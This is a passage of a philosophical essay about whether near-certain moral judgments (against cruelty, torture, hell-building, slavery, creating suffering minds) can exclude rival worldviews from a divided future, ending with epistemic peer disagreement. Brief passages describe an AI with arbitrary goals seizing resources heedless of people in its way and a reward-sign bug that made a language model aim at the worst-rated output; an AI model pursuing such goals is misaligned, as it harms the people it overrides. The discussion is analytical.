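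This is strong evidence that no society in the sample despised cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about attitudes to cruelty, since refraining from cruelty wasn't one of the seven behaviours and several of the listed examples are compatible with being cruel. The coders counted taking revenge as a form of reciprocity and going to war for one's group as a form of loyalty. Their guide described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". They also cite an earlier survey in which 90 of 168 societies thought vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and 38 thought it a moral duty.

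Paul Bloom, a psychologist who commented on the paper, thought it left out the most basic moral rule. He wrote that anyone who punches a stranger in the face, anywhere in the world, will have a lot to answer for, and that even babies seem to disapprove of hitting. Curry and colleagues replied that harm has no fixed moral value. Their theory predicts that people will condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some of the harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. Both sides therefore expect people to condemn an unprovoked attack on a neighbour, but they disagree about whether people condemn such attacks whoever the victim is, which is what matters to a persecuted minority.

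A sample of 60 also can't rule out rare exceptions. Curry and colleagues found approval of helping kin in 47 societies and disapproval in none. If a fraction *f* of all societies disapproved, the chance of finding none in a random 47 would be (1 − *f*)⁴⁷, which is below 5% only when *f* is above about 6%. So a few societies in every hundred could disagree without appearing in the data. For dividing resources, where only nine societies provided evidence, the threshold is 28%. Ethnographers also mostly describe what a community expects of its members, and seldom the private values of a dissenting few. When Bloom mentioned utilitarians who deny special duties to kin, and anarchists who reject deference, the researchers called such beliefs outliers. That is sensible when describing humanity, but the followers of a worldview can ask for a galaxy even if there are very few of them.

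Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven values, such as "alliance" for group loyalty, and counted how often the words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Words for most of the values appeared in most societies, with only small differences between regions.

The larger study's method is much cruder than hand-coding. Its word counts matched the earlier codes about 80% of the time, but mainly because most paragraphs contain none of the values. For family values, the word counts found 110 of the 138 relevant paragraphs and wrongly flagged 469 others. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. Word counts also can't distinguish a paragraph that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. The study is therefore good evidence that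 people everywhere discuss these subjects, but it adds little evidence about which side they take.

In one paragraph that Alfano and colleagues read, an ethnographer writes that among the Bedouin "to steal your enemy's cattle is not robbery but an exploit". In another, about the island of Wogeo, off New Guinea, relatives of boys who stole vegetables from another village thought it a good joke and a proof of their courage. Both groups could agree that robbery is wrong, because they don't count taking things from outsiders as robbery.

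Neither team recorded whether a rule protected outsiders, and neither looked for attitudes to slaughter or torture. Their findings therefore don't establish Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim that almost everyone has endorsed the moral fixed points, although the claim may well be true. An objector can fairly conclude from this research that no society is well documented as idealizing cruelty for its own sake, but the lack of reports would be better evidence if someone had searched for such a society.

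### People who enjoy cruelty

Psychologists have found people who enjoy hurting others. In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus offered volunteers a choice of unpleasant jobs, which included cleaning toilets, holding a hand in ice water and killing live insects in a grinder. Just over a quarter chose to kill the insects, not knowing that the grinder left them unharmed. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose this job. In a second experiment, volunteers could blast an innocent opponent with noise. Many did so when it was easy, but only those high in sadism would do a boring task first to earn the chance. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of responses to terrorist propaganda, summarises this work under the name "everyday sadism", a milder disposition than psychiatrists and courts usually see.

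About 7% of students in the relevant samples report sadism of this kind, according to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, though the true figure may be higher because few people like to admit it. *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* (2025) describes research in which people read short accounts of someone causing harm. Everyday sadism had a correlation of 0.44 with willingness to inflict similar harm in general, and 0.37 with willingness to inflict emotional harm. Its correlations with pleasure were weaker, at 0.22 and 0.13 respectively. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, which is substantial for a personality test, but participants were responding to imaginary cases.

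These findings don't show that everyday sadists hold a worldview that approves of cruelty. Someone who enjoys grinding up beetles may disapprove of that enjoyment, and the experimenters didn't ask whether their volunteers approved of themselves. Everyday sadists may also be able to satisfy their taste for cruelty without victims. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that they play violent games more than other people do, and that violent play was associated with a reduction in their bad moods. Their good moods didn't clearly depend on whether the game was violent, so there is only modest evidence that a game can replace a victim.

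### Entertainment and doctrine

Roman audiences are harder to dismiss, because a whole society paid for their enjoyment. For centuries politicians and emperors staged shows in which gladiators fought and condemned prisoners died in front of large crowds. The philosopher Seneca, in the seventh of his *Letters to Lucilius*, describes going to a midday show hoping for light relief and finding unarmoured men forced to kill each other while the crowd shouted for more. When a spectator says that one victim was a robber and a murderer, Seneca asks what the spectator has done to deserve having to watch.

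The spectator's defence appeals to justice. Cicero, who knew that some people found gladiators cruel, wrote that the eye could have no better training against pain and death than watching criminals fight. Pliny the Younger praised the emperor Trajan's games for teaching contempt for wounds. Most of the crowd presumably went for fun, but educated Romans justified the arena as deserved punishment and moral education. They could have agreed that killing people merely for pleasure is wrong and still kept the games, because they thought the games served these other purposes.

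The clearest doctrine in favour of cruelty comes from fiction. In the Marquis de Sade's *Philosophy in the Bedroom* (1795), a libertine called Dolmancé teaches a girl that cruelty is a natural impulse which civilisation has only weakened, and that other people's agony should mean nothing to us compared with our own slightest pleasure. He would reject the judgment that torture for pleasure is wrong. Readers still argue about how far Sade agreed with his characters, and no church or party ever adopted the doctrine. Some modern groups also reward cruelty. The FBI has warned about 764, an online network whose members coerce children into harming themselves and gain status by it. Some members say they want to bring society down, but that purpose probably doesn't fully explain their cruelty.

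On this evidence, the objector is nearly right about creeds. At least one written doctrine endorses cruelty for pleasure, and small groups practise something close to it, but no large or lasting community has taught it. However, a worldview doesn't need a scripture or an organisation. A man who would spend his share on victims has a sadistic worldview even if he has never defended it to anyone. If he would gladly be rid of his sadism, as an alcoholic may want to be rid of the urge to drink, then it is a motive he disowns, and he needs help more than exclusion.

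Whether sadists are real rivals therefore depends partly on who receives the shares. No claimant is likely to be a sadist if large groups such as nations or religions divide the future, but some will be if every person gets a share. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would knowingly use a share to torment others for fun. In a population of eight billion that is 8,000 people, and a near-certain judgment would exclude all of them. That is enough to refute the strong version of the objection, though it leaves Himmler's heirs with their shares. These sadists also make no factual mistake that better information would correct, unlike the sect that tortures to save souls.

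### Rivals that the past did not supply

Creeds that value cruelty for its own sake may be so rare because past tyrants needed help. Himmler couldn't kill millions of people himself, so he had to give thousands of ordinary men a reason they could live with. Very few people would kill just because their leader enjoyed it. If leaders moralise their violence partly to recruit helpers, the historical record is better evidence of which values can attract a following than of which values a person would act on if nobody else had to agree.

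Darya Saltykova, an eighteenth-century Russian noblewoman, tortured dozens of her serfs to death, often by giving orders to other serfs who couldn't refuse. The authorities ignored complaints for years before a court convicted her in 1768. A ruler with an obedient army of machines would also have helpers who couldn't refuse, and no higher court could stop him. The rarity of sadism would then be less reassuring. If 7% of people have some sadistic tendency, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen people has it is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Most people with that tendency would never torture anyone, but people don't gain absolute power at random, and those who want it most may be less kind than others.

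Artificial agents could have stranger worldviews. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that an agent which reflects on its own values can end up almost anywhere, because the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. He points out that the same reasoning applies to people, which supports Forethought's doubt that human values will converge. Human moral systems agree about familiar cases partly because people designed them to fit those cases, and they may diverge widely when applied without limit. For example, classical utilitarians have much in common today with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. With enough power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith is nonetheless wary of judging people by what they would do with the whole universe, and thinks that a great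 many humans would do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals.

However, very few of the unfamiliar goals an AI system might have involve suffering as an end. The system might instead want more computing power or a particular arrangement of matter, and it would be dangerous because it didn't care what happened to anyone in its way. Its attitude would be closer to Himmler's toward the Russians than to that of Sade's libertine, so a judgment against cruelty for pleasure wouldn't exclude its values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts mass suffering among the outcomes that are bad according to nearly all value systems, but lists as an open question how much to worry about agents with an unlimited appetite for resources. Such an agent might agree that suffering is bad, other things being equal, and still cause an enormous amount of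 it because more resources would always be at stake.

A few artificial agents might nonetheless pursue suffering directly. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the reward during one training run, so that the language model learned to produce the text that people had rated worst. The output was merely obscene, but a similar error in a powerful system could create a mind that aimed at what its designers most wanted to prevent, without necessarily enjoying it. A criterion against harming others "merely for the pleasure it provides" would then fail to exclude the cruellest rival of all. The criterion would have to rule out causing suffering for its own sake, whether or not anyone enjoys it. We can be almost as certain of this revised judgment, and it would exclude the sadist too if we count enjoying someone's pain as one way of wanting it for its own sake.

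## Stronger judgments and the certainty they lose

We can easily be sure that causing suffering for its own sake is wrong, partly because hardly anybody wants to do it. Stronger judgments have real opponents. Governments torture prisoners for information, many believers think God will punish the damned forever, and educated people once wrote books in defence of slavery. If one of these stronger judgments stays near-certain when we state it in words that its opponents accept, premise 3 is false in a way that matters. The credences below are rough guesses, and their order matters more than their values.

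### Torture in an emergency

Even firm opponents of torture disagree about whether it is always wrong. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) considers a captured terrorist who knows where an atomic bomb is hidden and would reveal its location only under torture. He thinks torturing the man would be permissible and perhaps even required. He adds that opponents of torture lose credibility when they refuse to answer questions about such cases.

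One justification for torturing the terrorist is that it is the lesser evil. McMahan expects most people to agree that it would be permissible to torture one innocent person for a year if nothing else would save a billion innocent people from the same treatment. But an interrogator who cared only about the lesser evil might torture the terrorist's small child in front of him if that would break his will sooner. McMahan prefers an explanation based on liability. The terrorist planted the bomb and still refuses to disarm it, so he, unlike his child, is responsible for the fact that someone must suffer, and justice requires that he be the one. The same principle allows a bystander to kill a man who is about to murder a child. Anyone who accepts that killing has to explain why torture is different, since a short period of torture may be less bad for the victim than death.

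Mayerfeld (2008), in *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, replies that such emergencies don't happen. The interrogator in the story knows that the prisoner planted the bomb, that torture will make him talk, and that the answer will come in time. Mayerfeld says there is no verified case of this in the history of counter-terrorism. One popular example is a 1995 plot to blow up eleven American airliners. A suspect in the Philippines confessed to it after 67 days of torture, but the police already had computer files that revealed the plot, which they had seized when they arrested him. Mayerfeld also cites the political scientist Darius Rejali's estimate that in the Battle of Algiers the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the Algerian independence movement.

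Mayerfeld doubts the liability argument as well. The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq knew that it would kill many civilians, so the argument might imply that an Iraqi could permissibly torture an American officer to learn which districts to evacuate. McMahan could accept this uncomfortable implication, so it doesn't refute the argument. The evidence that real interrogators don't know enough is much stronger, but it doesn't apply to the imaginary case.

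McMahan accepts most of this evidence, and he wants the law to ban torture without exception because officials considering torture judge their own case, unjust governments will exploit any exception, and powerful states can shield their torturers. He compares the ban to gun control, which leaves a few people unable to defend themselves against armed criminals but makes everyone safer overall.

The two judgments deserve different credences. Few people who have thought about McMahan's cases could be more than about 70% sure that no conceivable circumstances would justify torture. But someone persuaded by the evidence about real governments might be 95% sure that no government should ever authorise it. This second judgment has opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's proposal that courts issue torture warrants in extreme emergencies, and many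 states torture without a warrant. The judgment would also exclude the secret police, whom "gratuitous torture is wrong" does not exclude. However, confidence in it depends on how officials behave today, and a society with much more trustworthy officials would have less reason for the rule. On the other hand, interrogators who could be certain that a prisoner knew where the bomb was would probably have ways to find it without hurting him.

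Mayerfeld's evidence also affects who conflicts with the absolute ban. A worldview conflicts with a judgment only if its holders could expect to face a situation where they would violate it. If no one can foresee a disaster that torture could prevent, utilitarians don't conflict with the ban, and the ban excludes mainly the governments its proposers had in mind. Mayerfeld counts people as absolutists if they would allow torture only in cases too unlikely to be worth discussing.

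That reasoning is weaker for a future with many inhabited worlds. If a genuine emergency occurs on one planet in a million each century, a civilisation of a billion planets would have a thousand emergencies in that time. People who share McMahan's intuition would then conflict with the ban, and if he is right about what most people accept, the ban would exclude most people.

### Punishment without end

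For centuries, many Christians and Muslims have held that punishment in hell is endless. The leading defenders of this doctrine could accept the sentence "Endless punishment for finite wrongs is wrong" as it stands, even though it appears to condemn their view.

In *The Eternity of Hell's Torments*, a sermon from April 1739, the American minister Jonathan Edwards assumes that a punishment must be proportionate to the offence. He argues that our obligation to love and obey someone grows with how worthy they are, and that God is infinitely worthy. On his view, sin therefore violates an infinite obligation, which makes it an infinite evil that deserves infinite punishment. Because Edwards thinks that no sin is finite, he can defend hell and still accept that endless punishment for finite wrongs is unjust. Someone who defends torture in a particular case can likewise accept that gratuitous torture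 is wrong, because they think the torture they defend is not gratuitous.

The substitution test yields the judgment "It is wrong to torment someone forever for what he did in one lifetime." Edwards would accept this description of the act, but he clearly rejects the judgment. He also explains why we find it convincing. He thinks endless torment shocks us because we don't feel how evil sin is. When we hear of persecutors who amused themselves with the cries of an innocent child, he says, we do feel how evil they were, so the thought of a terrible punishment for them doesn't shock us. Davidson, writing in a journal of evangelical theology, thinks Edwards's defence has "perhaps never been successfully answered".

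One answer to Edwards's argument comes from Thomas Aquinas, who also defended eternal punishment. New Advent's *God's mercy and justice towards the damned* reproduces the relevant question from the supplement to his *Summa Theologiae*, which his followers compiled after his death. He reports the argument that an offence against an infinite God deserves infinite punishment. But in reply to another objection, he says that a punishment should fit the disorder in the act, not the dignity of the person offended, because otherwise every sin would deserve infinitely intense pain. Edwards's argument relies on the dignity of the person offended as its measure. It also ignores the limits of the offender, who can barely comprehend an infinite God and can't injure him. And Edwards's appeal to the persecutors shows at most that some people deserve terrible punishment, which could still come to an end.

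Aquinas relies more on other arguments. He points out that a punishment never has to last as long as the crime, since adultery takes little time and the law doesn't punish it for only a moment. A city may banish or execute an offender who has made himself unfit to live there, and mortal sin likewise cuts the sinner off from the society of the saints. He also holds that punishment should last as long as guilt does, and that the dead can't receive the grace that would remove their guilt. The comparison with exile supports permanent separation better than it supports permanent pain. The argument from guilt raises the question of why God withholds grace from the dead.

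The philosopher David Lewis thought that the doctrine of eternal punishment was a bigger problem for Christianity than the ordinary suffering that God allows. In a July 2000 letter to the philosopher Michael Tooley, printed in Stephanie Lewis's chapter of *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015), he calls eternal torment for insubordination monstrously unjust because it is so disproportionate. Even if everyone eventually submits and nobody is damned, he argues, a God disposed to punish in this way would still be horrendously evil. He also considers the suggestion that damnation is only separation from God, which the damned choose for themselves. He replies that, as a "contented atheist", he can testify that the separation isn't like torment. If it were, God could do much more to coax people out of it without taking away their freedom. After Lewis died, Philip Kitcher wrote up Lewis's outline as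 the essay *Divine Evil* (2007).

At the end of the letter, Lewis asked whether Christians share in the evil they attribute to God by endorsing it. He wanted to keep admiring his Christian friends but couldn't see how that was possible. If worldviews were excluded for approving of endless punishment, his friends' worldviews would be among the first excluded.

Many people would agree with them. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religious and spiritual beliefs*, report that 55% of American adults believe in a hell where people who led bad lives and died unrepentant suffer eternal punishment. The figure is 82% among evangelical Protestants, 77% among Muslims, 69% among Catholics and 25% among people with no religion. Far fewer accept Edwards's reasoning. In a 2020 poll reported by Earls (2021), 56% of Americans said that hell is a real place of eternal punishment, but only 26% agreed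 that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* gives figures of 57% and 23% from a more recent poll.

Someone can believe that God runs a hell without wanting to build one. They may leave judgment to God and spend a whole galaxy on churches and orchards. But building a hell may eventually be possible. In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked whether technology could lengthen life sentences like those an English court had given a mother and stepfather for murdering her four-year-old son. Her examples included extending prisoners' lives and running uploaded copies of their minds through centuries of hard labour. She later added that she doesn't advocate these methods.

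Some people apparently would inflict endless pain as punishment. A cross-cultural survey asked about a thousand people whether, for example, they would create a system that inflicted unbearable pain forever on those who deserve it. Roughly 10–14% of American respondents and 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements. Most people in China are not religious, so the attitude doesn't seem to depend on belief in God. The researchers had to discard many inattentive answers, and endorsing a statement in a survey is much easier than spending resources on torture. But even if the true share is a tenth as large, the group is far bigger than any plausible number of sadists.

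The case against a hell built by people is also stronger than the case against God's, because people make mistakes. A system that torments a billion convicts, only one in a million of them wrongly convicted, holds a thousand innocent people. After a million centuries they have together suffered a billion centuries of undeserved agony, and the total keeps growing. A defender of the system has to say that giving the guilty what they deserve is worth this suffering. Edwards's argument wouldn't help him, since the offence Edwards considers infinite is against God, and it doesn't follow that human beings may punish it.

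A reader might reasonably be 99% sure that building such a system would be wrong. The remaining doubt comes mostly from theories on which some people deserve endless suffering and the duty to inflict it outweighs the risk of error. A judgment against hell-building would exclude living people, who could not avoid exclusion by redefining a word.

### Slavery and servants who want to serve

The judgment that chattel slavery is wrong is the strongest counterexample to the triviality objection. Chattel slavery means owning human beings, buying and selling them, and forcing them to work. Its defenders would have accepted this description. Unlike the soldier who denies that his killing was murder, they called the practice slavery and said it was right.

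They included Aristotle, one of the greatest philosophers. In the *Politics*, he argued that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow another person's reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves. He thought such people were better off with a master, as a body is better off directed by a soul. He knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery rested on mere force, and he conceded that armies often enslaved people who were not slaves by nature, but he didn't conclude that the institution was unjust. Centuries later, Aquinas mentioned slavery alongside exile as a penalty that human law imposes, and remarked that both would last forever if people lived forever.

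George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who wrote in the 1850s, compared Southern slaves with factory workers in the free North and in England. He argued that employers paid as little as they could and dismissed workers who fell ill or grew old, while masters had to feed and house their slaves all their lives. He concluded that the slaves were better off, and that white labourers would benefit from having masters too.

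Fitzhugh's complaint about factories was partly true. But his account of slavery left out the whip and the auctions that separated parents from children, and slaves risked their lives to reach the states where he said workers were worse off. Abraham Lincoln noted that none of those who praised slavery wanted to be slaves themselves. Aristotle thought some people could follow reasons but not deliberate, but nobody has ever found a population like that. Almost everyone now thinks that both men were wrong, and would still think so if masters had been kinder. Confidence of 99.9% doesn't seem excessive. It is a separate question whether Aristotle should count as a competent opponent whose disagreement ought to lower that figure.

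The judgment would have excluded rivals that a ban on gratuitous torture would have allowed. Mayerfeld notes that even the American South before the Civil War had laws that limited the torture of slaves, although masters routinely ignored them. A slaveholder could sincerely endorse those laws and still keep his slaves.

The objector has two replies. The first is that slavery no longer has defenders, so the judgment now excludes nobody. But a few defenders remain. In 2014 Islamic State enslaved thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, and published a theological justification. The second reply is that slavery's defenders were wrong about the facts, and that good information would have changed their minds. This works fairly well for Aristotle but less well for Fitzhugh, who thought that security under a master was worth more than freedom. A well-informed person could still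 believe that.

The judgment becomes much less certain when applied to artificial minds that want to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making them. On his view, a robot with all the mental capacities of a person and a deep love of doing laundry is living the life it wants when it does your washing. It isn't acting against its will, and it wouldn't otherwise have existed with freer desires. Humans didn't choose the desires evolution gave them either, and nobody thinks a person is enslaved by her love of food or company.

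Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree, and they are especially worried about the temptation to build a mind that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its makers. They argue that if an artificial mind deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, its designers should give it a sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they gave it. Designers who make such a mind believe that its life matters less than someone's clean shirts have given it a false belief.

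Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take an intermediate position, which they stress is tentative. They don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with specific motivations. But they hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI can give it, and that consent may not be enough protection when designers can engineer it. They describe a single, unusually compliant mind that copies itself to meet the demand for compliant workers until there is an enormous exploited underclass, every member of which would consent.

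"Chattel slavery is wrong" isn't enough, because rivals will disagree about whether these servants are slaves. We can again replace the word with a description: "It is wrong to own and sell a mind that works gladly because its makers designed it to." Thoughtful people might be 60% or 70% confident in this. Most of what makes human slavery certain to be wrong is missing, since nobody captures the servant, beats it or separates it from people it loves. If nobody owns the servant and it could leave but never wishes to, it isn't a chattel slave, and Petersen can fully endorse "Chattel slavery is wrong."

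Forcing an artificial mind to work against its will is closer to historical slavery. If the mind had the moral standing of a human being, most people would probably be nearly as sure that this was wrong. But a rival who wants to do it will deny that the mind has this standing. If we are 99.9% sure of the judgment about slavery and only 50% sure that the mind can suffer or care about anything, we can hardly be more than about 50% sure that its owner is a slaveholder. The slave owner who denied that his slaves were fellow persons made a similar denial, but we can answer him much better than we can answer someone who doubts that a computer program is conscious.

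### Lives of agony

Creating a mind that will live in agony seems obviously wrong. The mind gains nothing by existing, and not creating it would have harmed nobody. But the judgment that creating such a mind is always wrong conflicts with some respectable moral theories.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, survey what different value systems imply about futures that contain vast amounts of suffering. They use a simple scale on which a predominantly happy life counts as +1 and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. Classical utilitarians want to avoid miserable lives, but might accept an astronomical number of them if that were the unavoidable price of an even larger number of happy ones. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a thousand of them were miserable, the total on this scale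 would be

0.999 × 10²⁵ − 0.001 × 10²⁵ = 0.998 × 10²⁵

which is 99.8% of the value of a world where everyone is happy. It would also contain 10²² miserable minds, which is tens of billions for every human being who has ever lived.

The utilitarian can defend this by pointing to ordinary parents. In any large country, some children are born every year with diseases that make their short lives almost entirely painful. Everyone knows this, and almost nobody thinks people should therefore stop having children. An absolute ban on creating populations that include miserable lives would make it wrong for the human race to continue. Antinatalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence, accept this conclusion, but few others do.

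Opponents can reply that parents take a small risk on behalf of a child who will probably have a good life, which is unlike deliberately creating a mind to suffer agony for others' benefit. Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Sotala and Gloor cite it as expressing the view that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. People who hold this view would refuse the utilitarian's star. Someone might be 85% sure that it is wrong to create a mind that is certain to suffer agony as a means to other people's happiness, however great. They can't be much surer while taking utilitarianism seriously, and many people waver when the harm is reduced to one miserable life and the benefit is increased to a billion good ones.

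The hard cases may be rare. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that designers may be able to create digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering, which would leave a utilitarian no reason to create miserable ones. The conflict would then be mostly theoretical, as with the emergency that justifies torture. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, though a well-off digital actor could play a character in pain, as human actors do. We can be nearly certain of this prohibition, since entertainment is such a poor reason to cause agony. It would exclude the values of a player who wanted the characters in his games to suffer for real, and perhaps those of companies that didn't care whether they did.

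The judgment rules out the most values if it covers animals. Farmers breed billions of chickens a year, and some critics believe that these birds' lives contain more suffering than anything else. If the critics are right, the judgment condemns the farmers and arguably their customers, who are most of humanity. But the farmers would say that the birds' lives are not mostly agony, or that a chicken's agony matters much less than a person's. We can't be more confident that the farmers violate the judgment than we are that both of these replies are wrong.

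### Where certainty survives

The table collects these judgments, worded so that their opponents would have to admit to violating them.

| Judgment | Rough credence | Who conflicts with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No circumstances could ever justify torture | 70% at most | Governments that torture, and most people if real emergencies occur |
| No government should authorise torture | 95% | Governments that torture, and supporters of torture warrants |
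| It is wrong to build a system that torments people forever | 99% | Perhaps one person in ten, on survey answers |
| It is wrong to own human beings and force them to work | 99.9% | Islamic State, and most slave societies of the past |
| It is wrong to own a mind designed to enjoy serving | 60–70% | Those who would make or buy such servants |
| It is wrong to create a mind for agony, whatever others gain | 85% | Classical utilitarians, if they can't avoid it |

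Certainty falls most where a judgment forbids a trade-off. People who would torture the terrorist agree that torture is terrible, and utilitarians agree that miserable lives are bad, but they think that preventing something even worse, or achieving a much larger good, can outweigh the suffering. To be certain that they are wrong, we'd have to be certain that no amount of good achieved or harm prevented could be enough, and most people aren't. Slaveholders, by contrast, usually say that the victim is fit only to obey, and would-be builders of hells that he deserves to suffer without end. We can reject these claims without settling how to compare one person's agony with the happiness of a billion.

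Credence also falls when a judgment has to cover unfamiliar victims. Someone who is 99.9% sure that enslaving humans is wrong may be only 50% sure that enslaving an unwilling program is wrong.

The judgments about slavery and hell-building therefore keep their certainty and some content. Both meet the 96% standard, and by that standard they refute the strong version of the objection. Neither meets the much stricter standard for a future of a million centuries, but that standard assumed that a century of the sect's torture was only four times as bad as a century of its decent life was good. A hell that held a billion people would be far worse, so a lower credence would justify keeping its builders out.

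The objector may instead argue that superintelligent advisers would talk these rivals out of their views before anyone divided the galaxies. That might work on someone who believes that some people are natural slaves. But someone who wants the guilty to suffer forever could know exactly what each convict had done and felt, and how many innocent people the system would trap, and still want to build the system.

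## Certainty in the face of a competent opponent

A person who has all the facts right and still wants to build a hell raises another problem for exclusion, separate from the wording of judgments. If a competent person who has thought as carefully as we have denies a judgment we feel sure of, our confidence ought to fall. If nobody competent denies it, it seems to exclude nobody. So no judgment is both near-certain and able to exclude a rival.

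This dilemma is a second argument for the triviality objection. Unlike the argument about wording, it applies even to a judgment as plain as "It is wrong to own human beings and force them to work".

The second half of the dilemma is false as it stands. Ignorant and prejudiced people can ask for a galaxy and misuse it, so a judgment that only they deny still excludes somebody. Islamic State's slavers were real rivals whether or not they were competent judges of morality. But the objector can ask how the authorities know that such people are incompetent. If the only evidence is that they deny the judgment, the authorities have assumed what they needed to show. The dilemma depends on how far a competent opponent should lower our confidence, and on whether anyone can recognise an incompetent one without first assuming that the judgment is true.

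### Equal weight

Philosophical work on disagreement usually concerns epistemic peers. You count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On this view, you should still think you are equally likely to be right after you disagree, even if you actually reasoned better than your peer.

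His argument starts with a horse race in which you think horse A won, and a friend whose eyesight and experience match yours thinks horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. If the two of you disagreed in this way over a hundred races, and nobody ever told you the results, you would expect to have been right about seventy times, and you would be more than 99.99% sure that you had the better record. You would be convinced that you were the better judge just because your friend disagreed with you, which is absurd. Only a confidence of 50% avoids this.

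Elga's general rule also covers people who aren't peers. When someone disagrees with you, your confidence should equal the probability you would have given to being right in such a disagreement, leaving aside your own reasoning on the disputed question. This makes near-certainty hard to justify against a competent opponent. Suppose you learn that Aristotle defended slavery and want to remain 96% sure that it is wrong, the confidence that a permanent exclusion needed in the earlier example. You must then think that in disputes like this you would be right 24 times for every time he was (96 to 4). If you consider him a peer, you should drop to 50%.

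Aristotle isn't the only judge, though. Elga accepts that if you have 99 peers who have examined a question independently and all disagree with you, they should swamp your own opinion. The same reasoning protects a judgment from a lone dissenter. Suppose we start at even odds on whether slavery is wrong, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right. Each vote that it is wrong multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote the other way divides them by 1.5. If those who condemn slavery lead by *n* votes, the odds in favour of their view are 1.5ⁿ to 1. A lead of eight gives

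1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6

or about 96%. One competent opponent therefore lowers our confidence a little, and it takes a great many to put near-certainty out of reach.

But on this model a vote of 504 to 496 would also justify 96% confidence, which nobody should believe. The calculation fails because real judges aren't independent. They have the same teachers, read the same books and often have the same interests, so a thousand opinions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how people came to agree, as well as on how many do.

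### Standing firm

Positions that reject the equal weight view are known as steadfast views. Elga describes two. The extra weight view gives your own assessment additional weight because it is yours. The right-reasons view, which he associates with Thomas Kelly, gives it additional weight if it is correct. When two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at least one has made a mistake, and Kelly sees no reason why someone who didn't should move toward the other's conclusion.

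The horse race is also an unusually easy case, because someone can look at a photograph of the finish. Kelly (2010) describes the equal weight view as requiring people in that case to stay agnostic until further evidence arrives. No photograph will settle whether building a hell is wrong, so anyone who suspends judgment about that may have to do so forever. Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so it seems to require its own defenders to become less sure of it.

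According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, steadfast views let people trust themselves but can lead to dogmatism. In Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin imagines two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about evidence that both know how to assess. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to check his own.

For someone dividing up galaxies, the greater problem is that every side can invoke steadfastness. On the extra weight view, the hell-builder may trust himself just as his critics may. On the right-reasons view, only the side that is right may trust itself, but each side will think it is right. Neither view gives them a procedure that all sides could accept in advance.

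A person may also be entitled to a belief without being entitled to act on it. The bioethicist Stephen Napier argues that people considering whether to harm or kill human beings should not act on beliefs about which they ought to be diffident. This seems to count against exclusion, but admitting a group that will torture its members also has victims.

### Who counts as a peer

Some disagreements don't call for any compromise. Elga takes an example from David Christensen, who is also sympathetic to the equal weight view. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first can reasonably remain confident. Elga explains that, before doing the sum, she would have thought that if her friend's answer struck her as insane, she was much more likely to be the one who was right. But if her friend found her answer equally insane, and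 each had been wrong about half the time in past disputes like this, her confidence that she is right should return to 50%.

Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, also defends equal weight but finds this explanation inadequate. He thinks the first diner is directly acquainted with the truth, and that no report of her friend's opinion could match this. Many people would claim the same acquaintance with the wrongness of torture for fun. But others can't easily check such a claim, and Aristotle might have made it about his view that some people are natural slaves.

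Elga's most important point for exclusion comes from an example in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent and well informed, but they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about nearly all of it. So even leaving aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about it and doesn't count her as a peer. Elga uses the example to explain why people can hold the equal weight view without giving up every controversial opinion.

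If Ann expects Beth to be wrong often enough, she should even become more confident when Beth disagrees. Suppose we think a sect answers yes-or-no questions about cruelty correctly only one time in five. If we learn that it rejects our judgment, we should multiply our odds of being right by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises a credence of 96% to about 99%.

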